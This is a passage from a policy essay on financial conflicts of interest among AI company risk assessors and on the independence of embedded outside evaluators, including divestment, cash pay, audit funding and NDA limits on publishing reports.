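Better reporting channels do not correct biased judgement. Other professions limit the financial interests of people who make important judgements. US auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, and federal officials generally may not take part in decisions that affect their own investments. Officials may still take part if they hold no more than $15,000 in listed shares affected by the decision. A researcher with $1 million of vested equity would hold about 67 times that amount.

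The least expensive reform is to record how much equity each assessor holds. Publishing exact holdings would invade people's privacy and could expose a young researcher with $50 million to theft or fraud, so a company might publish broad bands instead. However, experiments suggest that advice can get worse when the audience is told about the adviser's conflict of interest. A confidential register would avoid that problem, and an outside researcher could still use it to test whether people with more equity give lower estimates of the same risk.

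Recusal means people with a large stake take no part in a decision, but experienced safety researchers often hold the most equity. If 10 members of a 12-person team have more than $1 million each, excluding them leaves two people to judge the model. A company could instead let all 12 run tests and write up the evidence, and leave the release decision to people without equity. Those people would need enough expertise to notice a missing test and enough time to read more than the summary.

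A company could also require its assessors to sell their shares. At a private company they may have to wait for a tender offer, and at Anthropic they would need an exception to the limits on selling. A Californian who sold $10 million of shares acquired for very little could also owe well over $3 million in tax straight away. The US government lets officials who must sell investments defer some of the tax, but private-sector employees have no such relief.

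In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what they are. This does little at first, since a researcher who puts $5 million of Anthropic shares into a trust knows what it contains. The trust becomes blind only when the trustee sells those shares and buys something else. If the researcher can't sell the shares, the trustee can't either, so the trust doesn't become blind.

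An assessor who sells their shares may also still have unvested ones or expect another grant, and still wants promotion and the respect of colleagues. The advisers in Chen and Gesche's study stayed biased after their bonus ended, and the agents in Moore and colleagues' study were biased even on a fixed fee. Never giving assessors a stake is therefore probably better than removing it later, but some bias would remain.

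Paying risk assessors entirely in cash, or in shares of a broad index fund, would prevent most of the financial conflict, but it could leave them much worse off than colleagues paid in company stock. Someone who received $1 million of Anthropic RSUs at the February 2026 price of $25.91 would have had shares worth about $3.2 million at the listing in November. A colleague paid the same sum in cash to assess the company's models would have had about $2.2 million less. Skilled people might refuse the job or move to a team that builds products. The company could offer a higher salary, but no fixed premium is sure to match the gain on shares that might triple in price.

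Cash pay should also attract applicants who doubt that the company's shares will rise, some of whom may doubt its safety as well. Their views could correct the optimism of other staff or introduce a bias in the opposite direction. Cash pay would also remove a shareholder's incentive to get flaws fixed before they cause an expensive accident. The company could restore some of that incentive by paying part of an assessor's salary several years later, and reducing that part if the assessor had missed a serious fault that the tests should have revealed. Assessors might then become too cautious, since they would not lose pay for delaying a safe model.

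Pledging shares to charity does not remove the incentive for someone who cares about the charity's money, and Anthropic's match can strengthen it. It would be better for staff to give the shares early and for the charity to sell them as soon as the rules allow. The gift's value would then no longer depend on whether the next model looks safe. The charity would give up any later rise in the share price, which could be large given Anthropic's recent growth.

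No company has published a trial of any of these reforms. A company could run a small one by offering cash pay to a random half of the people joining its risk team, asking both halves to estimate the same risks privately, and comparing the estimates and resignations after two years. With 20 people in each half, the trial would detect only a large effect.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies every day. These evaluators could see failed tests, internal arguments and drafts that a visitor would miss. But the people who design the model would still choose much of what the evaluators see, unless the evaluators have a right to ask for documents and run new tests.

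*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they have not reported to their managers. It also warns that employees may censor themselves when a reviewer is present. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the reviewer tells management who said what.

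An evaluator may also lose future work by writing a severe report if the company chooses the evaluator, pays the fee and can end the contract. The strongest evidence on this comes from an experiment on pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there normally hired their own auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

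The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. AI evaluators also have no simple instrument for rechecking a judgement about catastrophic risk. The experiment is still good evidence that an outside audit can be nearly useless when the audited company controls it. AI companies could pay into a shared fund, and a body that none of them controls could assign the evaluators.

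Evaluators can also decline fees. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models. It still needs that access to do its work. An evaluator knows that a company unhappy with its report could invite someone else next time. A multi-year contract that the company could end only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, would make this pressure harder to apply.

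Confidentiality terms are hard to avoid because an evaluator may learn how to steal a model or make it dangerous. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend logging which files a reviewer opens and limiting access to what each person needs. These measures protect secrets without giving the company control over the reviewer's conclusions.

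Companies have sometimes controlled what outside evaluators publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR rightly disclosed this, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher report. A better contract would let the company remove specified technical details, require the evaluator to mark each removal, and leave the evaluator free to publish its overall judgement.

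How much of the review to make public is a separate choice. In the least demanding option Homewood and colleagues describe, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place but doesn't disclose the result. In the most demanding, it publishes a summary and shares the details privately with important outsiders. Acknowledgement alone could do harm, because people may assume that the company passed.

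These reviews also check only whether a company follows its own safety rules. A company with weak rules could follow all of them and release a dangerous model. To help with the test case, an embedded evaluator would need permission to judge whether the rules are good enough, and to publish that judgement if they aren't.

An evaluator who disagrees with a release may have even less legal protection than an employee. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a state-commissioned study, recommended whistleblower protections and legal protection for outside evaluators. SB 53 gives evaluators no protection from retaliation. The federal bill covers contractors, but Gitau and colleagues argue that it would miss people whose own organisation has a partnership with the AI company, because the AI company neither employs nor pays them. They propose covering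 anyone a company has given access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. Until a law does so, an embedded evaluator's freedom to warn will depend mostly on the contract they sign before starting.
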